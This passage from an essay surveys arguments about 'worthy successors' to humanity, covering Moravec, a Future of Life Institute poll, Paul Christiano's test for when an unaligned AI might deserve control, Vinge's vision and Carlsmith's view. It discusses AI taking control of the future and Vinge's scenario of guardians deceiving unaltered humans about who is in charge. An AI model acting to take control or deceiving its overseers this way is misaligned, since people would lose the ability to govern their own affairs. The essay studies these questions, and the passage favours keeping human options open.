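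Moravec relied on a more ordinary kind of consent. He expected people to buy a cleaning robot, then one that could learn, then one that claimed to be conscious, and to like each of them. Every purchase would be voluntary, but nobody would have decided to hand over control. His rule that people who want to become machines must leave Earth protects consent better, since each person decides only for themselves, but those who stayed would still depend on the goodwill of much more powerful neighbours.

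In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute did not ask about succession, so someone who would reject even the kindest successor could have given the same answer as someone who only wanted more safety tests. Still, the 64% clearly did not agree to let AI take control, since they wanted it to be controllable or never built.

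### When would an unaligned AI be worth having?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has asked which AIs would make good successors even if they weren't trying to do what people want. He considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the successor's future has to be worth more than 0.9.

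He guessed, with great uncertainty, that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. On that estimate, the average unaligned AI would fall far short of his standard, though particular ones might meet it. He thought further reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

Christiano suspects that people who are happy to let AI descendants do whatever they like are picturing children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also worries that compassion for AI could mislead people, because a company could design an AI to seem lovable whatever its goals were.

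Christiano's best candidate for a good successor is deliberately far-fetched. Researchers would simulate a planet until evolution produced a civilisation much like ours, then give that civilisation control of the real world. Its members wouldn't be trying to do what humans want, but they might care about similar things because they came from the same kind of process. Christiano also appeals to the golden rule, arguing that if people would want such a civilisation to give them a chance, they have some reason to give it one.

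Even so, he would keep such successors as a backup plan. With aligned AI, people could spend centuries working out what is worth doing and still hand over control at the end. This argument for keeping options open is stronger than any argument about kinship, because it works even for someone who expects AI to deserve the future eventually. It assumes that people would use the time to reflect. If a dictator used aligned AI to make his own values permanent, human control would close off the options too.

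### Vinge's best case

Vinge wrote that if people could have their most extravagant hopes, humans would become their own successors, the memory of their origins would soften any injustice, and nobody would have to die. People who chose to remain unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

This outcome does better on all three questions than replacement by a separate AI. The successors would presumably be conscious, they would start with human values, and each could have chosen to change. But the unaltered people would live under kind guardians who deceived them about who was in charge. An honest arrangement would give them real power over their own affairs.

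Vinge had doubts even about what would happen to the people who changed. He thought a mind that stayed the same size would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To live forever it would have to keep growing, and eventually minds might copy and merge parts of themselves. He suspected that ideas of good and evil depend on separate minds that communicate slowly, and so would not apply to such minds. It would also be hard to say who had consented to what if the person who agreed to the first change no longer existed as a separate individual.

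Carlsmith described a less extreme hope on the podcast The Trajectory. In it, the worthy successor is a wiser civilisation rather than a single new being, and AI helps people think more clearly and find out what is good. People could pursue this without first deciding whether they should eventually hand over control.
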